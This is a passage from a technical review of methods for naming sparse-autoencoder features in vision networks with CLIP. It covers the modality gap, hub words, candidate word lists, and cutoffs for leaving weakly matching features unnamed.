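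Some features may not resemble any word. Captions rarely mention that a photograph is slightly blurred or has a white background, so CLIP's training does little to align words with those directions. An SAE can still learn a blur feature if that feature helps reconstruct the embeddings. An SAE can also divide an attribute more finely than the word list does. Rao and colleagues found separate features for two kinds of bridge, both of which were named "bridges".

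General words can also match features for more specific things. People caption pictures of Labradors and corgis with "dog", so the embedding of "dog" should lie near the average of the embeddings of all the breeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in two pretrained CLIP models using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. General words were mostly closer to the words below them in the hierarchy than to unrelated words, which was much less true of a text encoder with random weights. A feature for Labradors will therefore have a fairly high cosine with "dog". Zaigrajew and colleagues similarly warn that "mammal" may match both a cat feature and a dog feature.

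If the hierarchy holds, a wrong name will often be related to the right one. However, both the theory and the measurements concern categories of objects, so they don't establish that attributes such as "striped", which apply to many kinds of objects, are arranged in an equally orderly way.

### The modality gap

Image embeddings and text embeddings form separate clusters in CLIP's space. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, attribute this observation to *Mind the Gap*, a 2022 paper by Liang, Zhang and colleagues. They describe the modality gap with the vector between the centres of the two clusters:

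g = x̄ − t̄

x̄ is the average image embedding and t̄ the average text embedding. The squared length of g measures the size of the gap.

Contrastive training can leave such a gap because it depends on how the scores compare with each other. If every image has the value a in some direction and every text has the value b, that direction adds ab to the score of every image-text pair, so it does not affect which text fits an image best. A large difference between a and b can therefore persist without causing classification errors.

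The gap can still affect naming because a dictionary vector describes a change within the image cluster, while a word's embedding also contains the offset that all texts share. Consider a two-dimensional example in which the feature's vector is (1, 0) and the shared text offset is (0, 1).

| Word | Text embedding | Cosine with the feature | Embedding without the offset | Cosine with the feature |
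|---|---|---|---|---|
| smile | (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | (0.5, 0) | 1.00 |
| portrait | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.62 | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.62 |

With the original embeddings, "portrait" becomes the name. After the researcher subtracts the offset, "smile" becomes the name and matches the feature perfectly.

The subtraction changes the result only through the lengths of the word vectors. In the direction of the feature, "smile" has a value of 0.5 and "portrait" a value of 0.4, both before and after. But a cosine divides by length, and the offset makes "smile" more than twice as long as it would otherwise be. The same is true in more dimensions, since

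dₖ · (Tₘ − t̄) = dₖ · Tₘ − dₖ · t̄

and the last term is the same for every word.

Subtracting the average this way is called centring. In practice, nobody knows the exact offset, so researchers estimate it by averaging many text embeddings. The choice of texts matters because the average also contains whatever meaning they have in common. Averaging only the two words in the example would give an estimated offset of (0.45, 0.75) and change the cosines to 0.20 for "smile" and −0.20 for "portrait". "Smile" would still be the better match, but a much weaker one. Subtracting the average of a list of only facial attributes would remove most of the words' face-related meaning. A large, varied set of captions is probably a safer basis for the estimate.

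Zaigrajew and colleagues centre image and text embeddings separately by subtracting each set's own average. After this step, one of their sparse autoencoders, trained only on images, failed to explain 0.2 per cent of the variance in ImageNet image embeddings and 2.6 per cent of the variance in caption embeddings. The image features can therefore reconstruct caption embeddings quite well once the difference between the two averages is removed. But a reconstruction can combine hundreds of features, so this doesn't mean that each word matches a single one.

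There is also evidence that many features belong to only one side of the gap. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's image and text embeddings together. Most of the features responded only to images or only to texts. Centring can't give an image-only feature a matching word, but the naming rule will still assign it the closest one.

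### Keeping or removing the SAE's bias

Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAE has a bias vector, b_pre, which it subtracts from each embedding before encoding and adds back after decoding. The dictionary vectors therefore describe departures from b_pre, so subtracting b_pre from the word embeddings as well seems consistent. They tried naming features with and without this step.

When they removed the bias, each feature's highest similarity to any word averaged about 0.1, and the best matches reached only 0.15 to 0.2. When they kept it, correct matches scored above 0.42. After inspecting matches by hand, they concluded that removing the bias understated how well features and words matched, so they kept it.

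This result is not evidence against centring, because Zaigrajew and colleagues had already centred the embeddings before training the SAE. The bias, b_pre, is a further offset that the SAE learned from images. Subtracting it from a centred word vector can make the vector longer without making its meaning clearer. For example, if b_pre is perpendicular to the dictionary vector, a fall in similarity from 0.5 to 0.2 means that the word vector is now 2.5 times as long.

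Zaigrajew and colleagues also report that more than 95 per cent of words had the same best-matching feature with and without the bias. But naming requires the best word for each feature, which can change even when the best feature for each word does not. If the two-dimensional example had a second feature, (−1, 0), both "smile" and "portrait" would match the first feature better than the second, whether or not the researcher subtracted the offset. Subtracting it would still change the first feature's name from "portrait" to "smile".

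This is because comparing features for one word involves only one word vector, whose length affects all the cosines equally. Comparing words for one feature, however, involves many word vectors, and subtracting a bias can change their lengths by different amounts. The 95 per cent figure therefore does not show how many features would get a different name.

### Hub words

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points are often the nearest neighbours of many others, an effect called hubness. Hubness can make some words the best match for far more features than they describe.

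One cause becomes visible when each similarity is split into two parts. Let d̄ be the average of all the dictionary vectors, and suppose that the dictionary vectors and word embeddings all have length one. Then

cos(dₖ, Tₘ) = d̄ · Tₘ + (dₖ − d̄) · Tₘ

The first part depends on the word but not on the feature, so it adds the same amount to the word's score for every feature. Suppose this amount is 0.10 for "photo" and 0.02 for "striped". A feature that responds to stripes will get the name "striped" only if the second part is more than 0.08 higher for "striped" than for "photo". Features that match every word weakly are the most likely to get the hub word as their name.

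Attempts to close the modality gap can make this problem worse. Sato and colleagues moved image and text embeddings towards each other by a chosen amount α:

x′ = x − αg

t′ = t + αg

At α = 0.5, the two averages coincide. Sato and colleagues then used the shifted embeddings for zero-shot classification on ten datasets. Small shifts improved accuracy, but larger ones reduced it, even though the gap kept shrinking. At the best setting for each dataset, the shift corrected 3,487 predictions in total and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the worst setting, it corrected 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong. On average, 67 per cent of these new errors went to five classes per dataset.

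The algebra explains why some classes attract so many predictions. Before the embeddings are rescaled to length one, the new score is

x′ · t′ = x · t + α x · g − α g · t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The third term, −α g · t, does not depend on the image, so it gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty. Because g is the average image minus the average text, the bonus is largest for class descriptions that resemble the average text more than the average image.

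Sato and colleagues found that classes with a larger bonus gained more predictions at α = 0.5, with a rank correlation averaging 0.80 across the ten datasets. When they subtracted the bonus from the scores, predictions became less concentrated, and accuracy partly recovered in most cases. This is good evidence that the bonus causes the concentration, at least for this type of correction.

The experiments concern classification, but the algebra suggests how to avoid the problem in naming too. If a researcher shifts both the dictionary vectors and the words, each word receives the same kind of bonus for every feature. Shifting only the words avoids this problem, because the extra term, α dₖ · g, is the same for every word. There is also no clear reason to shift a dictionary vector, since it represents a change in an embedding rather than a position in the image cluster.

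This argument assumes that the SAE has a constant vector to represent the average image embedding. Rao and colleagues write their SAE without one. In that case, the dictionary vectors must also reconstruct that average, and some may contain part of the modality gap.

Other corrections act on the scores. The simplest is to subtract each word's average similarity with all the features, which removes the bonus d̄ · Tₘ. SoftWPMI's correction for common words does something similar in activation matching. Another option is CSLS, a score that Lample, Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2018 for translating words between languages:

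CSLS(k, m) = 2 cos(dₖ, Tₘ) − r(k) − r(m)

Here r(m) is the word's average cosine with the features closest to it, and r(k) is the feature's average cosine with the words closest to it. Only r(m) affects which word is chosen for a given feature. A word that lies close to many features has a high r(m), so it needs a higher cosine with the feature to be chosen as its name.

For example, suppose "photo" has a cosine of 0.30 with a feature and an r(m) of 0.29, while "striped" has a cosine of 0.28 and an r(m) of 0.20. Without r(k), the CSLS scores are 0.31 for "photo" and 0.36 for "striped", so "striped" now ranks higher. Like SoftWPMI's correction, CSLS can penalise a word that accurately describes many features.

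In Sato and colleagues' tests, CSLS with ten neighbours roughly halved the accuracy lost to excessive shifting, but accuracy was still lower on all ten datasets when predictions were more concentrated. Centring images and texts separately made the results almost independent of α, but its effect on accuracy before any shift varied by dataset.

CLIPRefine, which trains CLIP further to reduce the gap, largely maintained or improved accuracy. But the further training changes the image embeddings, so a researcher naming features would have to train a new SAE, and the names would describe the refined model instead of the original.

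A researcher can look for hub words by counting how many features receive each name. A high count suggests a hub word but doesn't prove it, because a face network may contain many smile features. Sato and colleagues recommend comparing the concentration of predictions with the true distribution of classes, but nobody knows the true distribution of names for hidden features. The researcher would need to check whether features that share a name respond to similar images.

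### Features outside CLIP's space

Most networks don't share a space with CLIP, even when their vectors have the same length. The face vectors that Todorov and colleagues studied and the embeddings of the base-size CLIP both contain 512 numbers. But the two networks were trained separately, so the 17th number in one has no particular relationship to the 17th number in the other, and a cosine between a face feature's direction and a word's embedding would be meaningless.

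One solution is to learn a map from the other network's space into CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues took this approach with a linear map in *Text-to-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023). To fit such a map, a researcher can run the same images through both networks and choose a matrix A and a vector b that make this error small:

Σ ‖A f(xᵢ) + b − I(xᵢ)‖²

f(xᵢ) is the other network's vector for image i and I(xᵢ) is CLIP's embedding of the same image. The images need no labels or captions, because CLIP's embeddings serve as the targets.

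The map can then translate a feature's vector d. Adding d to the input changes the output by

[A(f + d) + b] − [A f + b] = A d

The constant b cancels, so the translated direction is A d. The researcher can compare it with the text embeddings in the usual way.

The translation can fail if CLIP hardly represents what the feature detects. For example, a face network might have a feature for the distance between the eyes, which CLIP's embedding may barely reflect. The vector A d would then be very short, and small errors in the map would determine its direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the feature could still get a name with a high score. Checking the length of A d would help identify such cases.

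The map also depends on the images used to fit it. If an attribute is missing or rare in those images, the map can translate it badly with little effect on the total error. Probe images have a similar problem with missing or rare attributes. Direction matching is therefore less independent of image collections when the network lies outside CLIP's space.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose concepts would need this kind of translation. The method learns 1,024 reference vectors, called prototypes, from DINOv2 features without labels or text. For each image, it selects up to 16 prototypes and assigns every location to one of them. The prototypes often correspond to parts of objects, such as a bird's wing or a boat's sail.

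People can recognise many of these parts even though the prototypes have no names. Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 participants examples of a prototype and asked which of four regions in a new image it corresponded to. Participants were right 69 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. Many of the prototypes could probably be described by a suitable word, but the training provides no way to find it.

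Using CLIP as the image encoder would make naming easier, but it might produce worse concepts. Pardyl and colleagues tried their method on several encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. With the same number of prototypes, DINOv2 gave the best results on seven of eight measures of concept quality.

A linear map made for whole images would not transfer well to these prototypes. DisParQ combines features from several layers of DINOv2 and increases their spatial resolution, so each prototype represents a small image region and lies in a different feature space. A better map would be fitted to pairs of DisParQ's region features and CLIP embeddings of the corresponding crops.

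A prototype is also a position rather than a direction, because DisParQ assigns locations according to their distance from each prototype. A prototype w therefore translates to A w + b. Subtracting the translation of the average region feature w̄ gives the direction A(w − w̄), which the researcher can compare with centred words.

DisParQ separately records how each occurrence of a part differs from its prototype, such as which type of wheel a car has. These differences might be more useful than the prototypes for finding attributes like "striped", since a prototype mainly identifies the part. A researcher could also avoid the map by cropping the regions assigned to a prototype and scoring them with CLIP, but this would be activation matching and would again require probe images.

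### Training CLIP to have features that words activate

Sparse CLIP builds the features into CLIP itself. Qin and colleagues make two main changes to CLIP's training. They expand the final embedding from 768 to 55,296 numbers and apply ReLU so that none is negative. Each number is a feature that both images and texts can activate. In the version they use for naming, about 0.5 per cent of the features are active at a time.

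These changes encourage images and texts to use the same features. Before scaling for length, the similarity between an image and a text is

x · t = Σ xⱼ tⱼ

No term in the sum can be negative, so a feature raises the similarity only when both the image and the text activate it. Qin and colleagues found that most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text, unlike the SAE features that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied.

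Qin and colleagues name features by passing 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which words activate each feature most. If the text embeddings have length one, a word's activation equals its cosine with the feature's axis, so this is the same as direction matching with that axis as the feature's vector.

The scaling also favours words that activate few features. A word that activates 260 features equally reaches only 0.06 on each, while a word that activates four equally reaches 0.5. This should make it harder for a vague word to become a hub, but it could also give a broad feature an overly specific name.

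In an example of the second possibility, Qin and colleagues describe a feature as "British" because its top images show British currency, buildings and food. Its top words are mostly city names, so using only the first word would probably name the feature after one city. They report that the top words and images agree closely for most features, such as those for dogs, cats and David Beckham.

They also tested whether features found through words affect how a system describes images. They connected Sparse CLIP to a language model and asked it for the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they switched off the features that the correct label activated most, the answers moved away from that label. Strengthening another label's features moved the answers towards that label, although strong changes to many features often produced abnormally long responses. The results support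 the link between words and image features, but they concern object labels and don't measure how often a feature's top word is correct.

Sparse CLIP and an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison both average 75.1 per cent accuracy on six standard classification tests. Sparse CLIP is worse at finding the right image for a caption. Its first result is correct 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suggest that Sparse CLIP may concentrate on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test often mention several.

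The method requires training a new model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, so it can't name the features of an existing CLIP. The names also apply only to a particular stage of training. As training progressed, one feature's name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham", and another feature that had responded to footballers in general came to respond specifically to Lionel Messi.

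## Choosing the list of candidate words

Activation matching and direction matching can only name a feature with a word from the list. If a feature responds to goatees and the list has "beard" but nothing more specific, the best possible name is "beard". If the list has no words for facial hair, both methods will return a word for something else that tends to appear in the same pictures.

### Where the lists come from

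Broden has 1,376 labels in six categories, each for something that annotators could see and mark in a photograph. Oikarinen and Weng note that these labels do not include ImageNet's class names. Both they and Rao and colleagues instead used 20,000 common English words. This list covers many more subjects, but a word's frequency is a poor guide to whether it describes anything visible.

Image captions are another source of candidate words. SpLiCE, introduced by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues in 2024, uses frequent words and word pairs from the captions in LAION-400M. It approximates an image's embedding by a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. Because the words themselves form the dictionary, each component has a name from the start, whereas the dictionary vectors an SAE learns must be named afterwards. However, SpLiCE can represent an attribute missing from the list only as a mixture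 of other words. Caption words suit CLIP, which was also trained on web captions, but people rarely mention the obvious in captions.

Qin and colleagues built the list for Sparse CLIP from WordNet, which groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets. They took only the first word of each set to limit overlap, then added 20,000 common words to cover informal English. The resulting list has 98,619 words. Adding the common words probably brought back some synonyms.

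In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of small image patches and name its features by direction matching. They found that the lists in earlier work were often too limited for specific features, so they merged five sources: the common words, the 40,000 most frequent words in LAION-400M captions, SpLiCE's word pairs, and two collections of words and multi-word expressions that people had rated for concreteness.

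Some lists are short and closed because researchers wrote them to annotate a particular dataset. SUN Attributes has 102 labels for scenes, and CelebA has 40 for faces.

| List | Contents | What it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,376 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours | Anything that nobody annotated |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common English words | Phrases and rare, specific words |
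| SpLiCE | Frequent words and word pairs from web captions | Attributes that captions leave out |
| Sparse CLIP | 98,619 words from WordNet and the common-word list | Descriptions that are not dictionary entries, such as "tree in field" |
| CFM | Common words, caption words, and rated words and expressions | Names for shapes and textures that English has no word for |
| SUN Attributes | 102 attributes of scenes | Almost everything else |
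| CelebA | 40 attributes of faces | Most objects, and anything in the background |

A closed list works well for finding which features represent a given set of attributes, but badly for finding what an arbitrary feature represents. For example, a network trained on photographs of celebrities might have a feature for microphones. CelebA's list has no label for microphones, so the feature could be given the label for an open mouth, because many people holding microphones are singing or speaking.

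Rao and colleagues named the features of an SAE using only the 102 labels of SUN Attributes. The SAE had 8,192 features, or about 80 per label. They discarded features that matched their label poorly and merged those that shared a label. For each image, they then compared the attributes indicated by the remaining features with those marked by annotators. The overlap (attributes in both sets, divided by attributes in either) averaged 18 per cent. Scoring the images directly against the labels with CLIP gave 22 per cent, so much of the disagreement with the annotators probably comes from CLIP rather than the SAE.

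### What changes when the right name is on the list

Oikarinen and Weng tried five lists of candidate words on the output units of their ImageNet ResNet-50, keeping the network, the probe images and CLIP the same. They measured how close each name was in meaning to the unit's true class using two text encoders, a general sentence encoder and CLIP's own.

| List | Similarity to the true class (sentence encoder) | Similarity to the true class (CLIP) |
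|---|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.420 | 0.739 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.416 | 0.746 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.470 | 0.766 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.526 | 0.790 |
| ImageNet's class names | 0.975 | 0.990 |

The Broden labels do about as well as 3,000 common words with fewer than half as many entries, probably because they all describe visible things. Doubling the list from 10,000 to 20,000 words helped as much as more than tripling it from 3,000 to 10,000, so the benefit of adding words had not begun to level off.

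The jump to 0.975 comes from replacing a list that mostly lacks the right answers with one that contains all of them. The evidence about the units is no better, since the activations and CLIP's image embeddings are the same in every row. Many ImageNet classes have multi-word names such as "great white heron", which can't appear on a list of single words. The best available answer may be "heron", which is correct but scores below 1.

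With the class names as the list, 95 per cent of the units receive exactly the right name, which gives a similarity of 1. The average similarity is 0.975, so the wrong names must average about 0.49, slightly below the average for all names from the 20,000 common words. The high average for the class names therefore comes from the exact matches.

Part of the improvement may come from using a shorter list, since the class names replace thousands of words that could have scored higher than the right one. Testing the 20,000 words and the class names together would show how much this matters. The results for common words are a more realistic guide for hidden features, because nobody knows the right names for those in advance.

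A longer list also contains more unrelated words that could match a feature by accident. For M random directions in a space of d dimensions, the highest cosine with a given feature is roughly

√(2 ln M / d)

In a space of 512 dimensions, this gives 0.12 for 40 words, 0.20 for 20,000 and 0.21 for 100,000. Word embeddings aren't random, so the real figures will differ. But the slow growth suggests that accidental matches are only a weak reason to prefer 20,000 words to 100,000.

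### Missing words and plausible substitutes

Rao and colleagues edited their list to see how the names would change. Of the two features named "bridges", one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. After they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature received the matching phrase. When they removed "bridges" from the original list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities each with a prominent bridge of the relevant type.

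Two features named "tree" showed the same pattern. Their names became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" when the list included more specific phrases, and "ornaments" and "branches" when "tree" was removed.

Names like "prague" are misleading because they are plausible. A vision network could have a feature for Prague, so a person who saw only the name would have no reason to suspect that a word was missing from the list. A researcher could check this by comparing the feature's activations on arch bridges in other cities with its activations on views of Prague without a bridge.

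Rao and colleagues chose these two pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often a missing word has this effect. But some of their other names look like substitutes too. One feature responds to images with two of something, including two people, dogs or cats, and is named "bros", though "pair" might describe it better. In CFM, some features for shapes or textures have no obvious English name and are named after a similar-looking object. Wittenmayer and colleagues give "pigs knuckles" as an example.

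A researcher who suspects that a word is missing can add it and name the feature again. The researcher can also judge a name by the runners-up. The name "bridges" is more credible if the next-best words are "prague" and "viaduct" than if they are unrelated to bridges.

Adding words to the list can't reveal features that the SAE never learned. Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on CC3M and did not find features as specific as the parts of a bird's body. Adding "hooked beak" would therefore not reveal a beak feature, but the phrase could become the wrong name for a feature that responds to birds of prey.

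### Synonyms, translations and abstract words

Suppose a list taken from web captions contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and CLIP was trained on enough German and French captions to learn all three. A feature for blue could receive any of these names, depending on small differences between the words' embeddings.

Adding synonyms to the list doesn't make a wrong word more likely to be chosen. In direction matching, a word's cosine with the feature doesn't depend on the other words on the list. In activation matching with WPMI, adding "blau" as a synonym for "blue" lowers CLIP's probability for every other word on a given image by the same factor. The ratio between the probabilities of "blue" and "sky" therefore stays the same, although the correction for common words can shift slightly.

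Words with the same meaning cause problems when researchers count or compare names. If a layer has twelve features for blue, a count might show five for "blue", four for "blau" and three for "bleu", and understate how much of the layer represents the colour. A change from "blue" to "bleu" between two networks would look like a difference in what they learned. Synonyms also make names less stable when the probe images change. Yan and colleagues proved a guarantee for sets of candidate names, but it requires the right word to outscore every other word by a fixed margin, which is impossible if two words fit equally well.

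One way to handle variants of a word is to match them all and then give them a common label, so that "blau" and "bleu" both become "blue". This lets the matching use whichever spelling CLIP represents best. A dictionary such as WordNet is more reliable than CLIP embedding similarity for deciding which words to group, since words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings.

Some candidate words have several meanings. Replacing "boxer" with "boxer dog" and "boxer in a ring", for example, gives the text encoder enough context to distinguish the two meanings.

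Some common words have no clear visual meaning. Rao and colleagues report that a picture of a football field activated a feature named "districts" and a memorial plaque activated one named "truth", and they judged both to be errors. Wittenmayer and colleagues try to exclude such words using concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (highly concrete). They keep words that score above 2.5 and multi-word expressions that score above 2. They describe this filter only for the rated collections, so abstract words can still enter through the list of common words.

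A concreteness filter may also remove useful attributes. People can often recognise a tired face or an elegant room, but "tired" and "elegant" are less concrete than "spoon". Researchers should check which adjectives the filter removes before applying it.

### Phrases and prompt wording

Many attributes need more than one word, but including every combination is impractical. A list of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered pairs, most of them meaningless. Taking frequent pairs from captions, as SpLiCE does, keeps the number manageable but favours what people often write about.

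Phrases can also be too specific. If the list includes "smiling woman" but not "smiling" or "smiling man", a feature that responds to all smiles could be named "smiling woman", which would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on gender. This risk is lower when the list includes each attribute on its own and the same combinations for every group.

Wittenmayer and colleagues found that the usual templates, such as "a photo of a {}", favour nouns. They therefore write ten templates for each of three parts of speech. "A photo of someone {}" is one for verbs, and "something that is {}" is one for adjectives. For each word v and part of speech p, they average the ten text embeddings and scale the result to length one, which gives Eₚ(v). The word's score for a feature with vector f is its best score across the three forms:

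s(v) = maxₚ cos(f, Eₚ(v))

This allows "smiling" to be scored as "a photo of someone smiling" instead of the ungrammatical "a photo of a smiling". It can also separate two meanings of a word. A feature for the fruit should match the noun form of "orange" best, while a feature for the colour should match the adjective form. Both features would be named "orange", so recording which form scored highest helps to tell them apart.

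Templates also make the candidates' embeddings more alike. If every text begins with "a photo of a person who is", every embedding contains some of the meaning of "person". Centring, which subtracts the average embedding, removes much of this shared part, provided the average comes from texts that use the same template.

### General and specific names

The list also limits how specific a name can be. If it has no breed names, a Labrador feature and a corgi feature will probably both be named "dog". Even if it includes them, "dog" will still score high and may be chosen instead.

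CFM makes this harder by using a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its 8,192 features into six groups. Training requires the first group to reconstruct the embedding on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. As a result, the early features capture general content and the later ones add details that the earlier groups missed. A later feature's dictionary vector may therefore represent only the difference between a specific thing and a general one. For example, when Wittenmayer and colleagues matched the vector of the feature for baked potatoes on its own, they got the name "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

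Their solution is to add the vectors of related, more general features before matching. To find these, they measure how often two features are active on the same image patch:

Cᵢⱼ = (total activation of j on patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j)

If Cᵢⱼ is at least 0.75, feature i becomes a parent of feature j. Suppose a feature for broad grins has a total activation of 100, of which 90 falls on patches where a general smile feature is also active. The ratio is 0.90, so the smile feature is a parent of the grin feature. If the smile feature has a total activation of 1,000, of which 150 falls on patches where the grin feature is active, the ratio in the other direction is only 0.15. Using patches instead of whole images prevents a feature for fields from becoming a parent of one for cows just because the two often appear in the same photograph.

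The vector for naming feature j is then

vⱼ = b + 1.33 (wⱼⱼ dⱼ + Σₐ Cₐⱼ wₐⱼ dₐ)

The sum runs over the parents a of feature j. Here dⱼ and dₐ are dictionary vectors, b is the decoder's constant vector, and wₐⱼ is the average activation of feature a on the 30 patches that activate feature j most. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the factor 1.33 by experiment, to strengthen the features relative to b. The result approximates what the SAE would reconstruct for a typical baked-potato patch if only this feature and its parents were active. Including the parents changes the name to "Baked Potato".

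A simplified two-dimensional example shows why adding the parent helps and how it can go wrong. The first dimension represents potatoes in general, and the second represents the difference that baking makes. The word "potatoes" has the embedding (1, 0), and "baked potato" has (1, 0.2). The constant b is zero.

| Vector used for naming | Cosine with "baked potato" | Cosine with "potatoes" |
|---|---|---|
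| Feature alone: (0, 0.2) | 0.196 | 0 |
| Feature plus parent: (1, 0.2) | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Feature plus three times the parent: (3, 0.2) | 0.991 | 0.998 |

Without the parent, the right name scores only 0.196, about as high as the best of 20,000 random directions would score in 512 dimensions. An unrelated word such as "Inspiron" can easily score higher. Adding the parent once makes "baked potato" the best match, but adding too much of it makes "potatoes" score highest.

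Wittenmayer and colleagues still find names that are too general. In a family of features under "sun lounger", the relations make sense and the features respond to the right parts of the image, but several of the more specific features have such names. They suggest that the list may lack the right words or that CLIP may not align images and text well enough at this level of detail. The potato example suggests a third possibility, that the parents sometimes contribute too much.

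The parent relations are not always right either. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 1,000 pairs of features without marking which was the parent. It judged both features to be consistent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its direction matched CFM's in 300 of these (80 per cent). A reversed relation would add a specific feature's details to a general one, which could make the general feature's name too narrow.

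### Selecting attributes from the images

Another approach uses the images to choose the candidate words. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply it to image classification in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. They began with an existing method in which GPT-3 lists attributes for each class, and CLIP compares an image with texts that combine the class name and an attribute. This method classified 59.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. When they removed the class names from the texts, leaving only the attributes, accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent.

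They attribute the poor result to how GPT-3 chose the attributes. GPT-3 received only the class name, so it described what the class usually looks like. For example, it listed "red" for strawberries, which is wrong for every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings.

Gare and colleagues use CLIP to score a large pool of attributes against example images. They estimate how strongly each attribute goes with each class, either by averaging its scores over the class's images or by training a linear classifier on the scores. They keep the highest-ranked attributes for each class. For sketches of strawberries, these include "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

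With five attributes per class and no class names, selecting from GPT-3's pool raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. Using a larger pool from two attribute datasets, VAW and LSA, raised it to 23.8 per cent. Gare and colleagues conclude that the attributes are informative because of the selection, not the vocabulary. In their results, however, the vocabulary mattered at least as much, since the larger pool added 4.4 percentage points and the selection 3.9. The gap between the pools was much wider when they used 16 images per class and removed the limit of five attributes, with GPT-3's pool reaching 18.1 per cent and the larger pool 45.5 per cent.

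The selected attributes still come from a pool that someone assembled beforehand, so a word missing from that pool cannot be selected. FALCON comes closer to an open list by taking words from captions, but it can only use words that appear in its caption collection.

Applied to naming features, the simplest version of Gare and colleagues' procedure is a form of activation matching. The images that strongly activate a feature take the place of a class, and averaging CLIP's scores over them ranks the words for that feature. It may be more useful to shorten a long list before naming begins, by removing words that fit none of the probe images. This can remove attributes that are rare in the probe set, and since CLIP is used for both selecting and naming, a word that CLIP matches poorly to images may disappear without anyone noticing.

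A list chosen in advance is better for comparing networks or datasets. If each dataset had its own list, the same feature could get different names just because the candidates differed. To describe a single dataset, a list adapted to its images may give more fitting names.

### Building a list for a dataset of faces

Suppose a researcher wants to name the features of an SAE trained on a face recognition network, using CelebA photographs as probe images. They could build the list as follows.

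1. **Start with the known attributes.** CelebA's 40 labels provide a base that the researcher can later check against the annotations. The labels need rewriting as ordinary English, so "Wearing_Hat" becomes "wearing a hat".

2. **Add what the labels leave out.** The features may respond to freckles, braces, headphones or face paint. They may also respond to things that have nothing to do with the face, such as a microphone, a white background or stage lighting. Without words for these, features that detect them will receive names for facial attributes. Captions of portraits are a good source of further candidates.

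3. **Add general and specific terms.** For each attribute, the researcher includes a broad word and several narrower ones, and records how they are related. If a feature's best match is "goatee" but "beard" scores almost as high, the record makes it easy to report the more cautious name.

4. **Group the synonyms.** All the variants stay on the list for matching, but each group has one label for reporting.

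| Label for reporting | Variants for matching | More specific terms |
|---|---|---|
| glasses | glasses, eyeglasses, spectacles | sunglasses, round glasses |
| facial hair | facial hair, whiskers | beard, moustache, goatee, stubble |
| smiling | smiling, smile | broad grin, closed-mouth smile |
| blurred photograph | blurred, blurry, out of focus | motion blur |

5. **Remove unsuitable words.** These include words with no visual meaning and foreign duplicates. Offensive terms and judgements about people, such as "trustworthy", need particular care because a photograph can't show whether they are true.

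6. **Choose the wording.** "A photo of a person with {}" suits "freckles", and "a photo of a person who is {}" suits "smiling", but neither suits "white background". The researcher writes several templates for each type of candidate, averages their embeddings, and centres the results before direction matching.

7. **Try the list on some of the features.** The researcher names a random tenth of the features and inspects their top images. If many unrelated features share a name, or several names are odd in the same way, a word is probably missing. For instance, three features named "singer" might turn out to respond to microphones, stage lights and open mouths, and each of these should then be on the list.

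8. **Fix the list and name the remaining features.** Any check of accuracy should use only these features, since the researcher adjusted the list to suit the first tenth. The list should be published with the names, so that others can see which alternatives each name had to beat.

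## When the best match should not become a name

Activation matching and direction matching both rank the words on a list, and every ranking has a top word, so even a feature with no recognisable content gets a name. For example, CLIP-Dissect named a feature in the first layer of ResNet-152 "music", but Oikarinen and Weng report that neither human annotators nor the captioning model MILAN could find a clear concept for the feature. To avoid such names, a researcher needs a rule for leaving features unnamed.

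### How well the best word matches by chance

A natural minimum for naming a feature is that its best match should score higher than the best match expected by chance. If a feature's vector and a word's embedding are random directions in d dimensions, their cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.044 for 512 dimensions. The best of M words lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average, which gives the earlier estimate of √(2 ln M / d), or 0.20 for 20,000 words. This is a rough calculation, not a published threshold, and a more exact version gives about 0.18. The highest chance match also rises with the number of features. With 8,192 features, the same formula gives about 0.27 for the highest of all 164 million cosines.

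Real text embeddings are not spread evenly, and this can matter much more than the length of the list. If the words and the features vary mainly along the same 100 dimensions, the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.20. Synonyms lower this value, but by less, because they leave fewer independent candidates.

It is safer to base the cutoff on the scores that arise by chance. A researcher can generate artificial vectors with the same average and covariance as the real dictionary vectors, name them from the same list and record their best cosines. For activation matching, the researcher can shuffle each feature's activations among the probe images. Suppose 95 per cent of the artificial vectors have a best cosine below 0.31. A best cosine of 0.30 is then weak evidence for a real feature's name. A cutoff of 0.31 would still give names to about 5 per cent of meaningless features, or roughly 410 if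 all 8,192 were meaningless.

### Filtering by similarity, ratio and duplicates

Zaigrajew and colleagues used stricter rules on SAEs trained with the large CLIP, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. They required the best match to have a cosine above 0.42 and to be more than twice as strong as the next one. They also kept only the highest-scoring word for each feature, because the list contained variants such as "bird" and "birdie".

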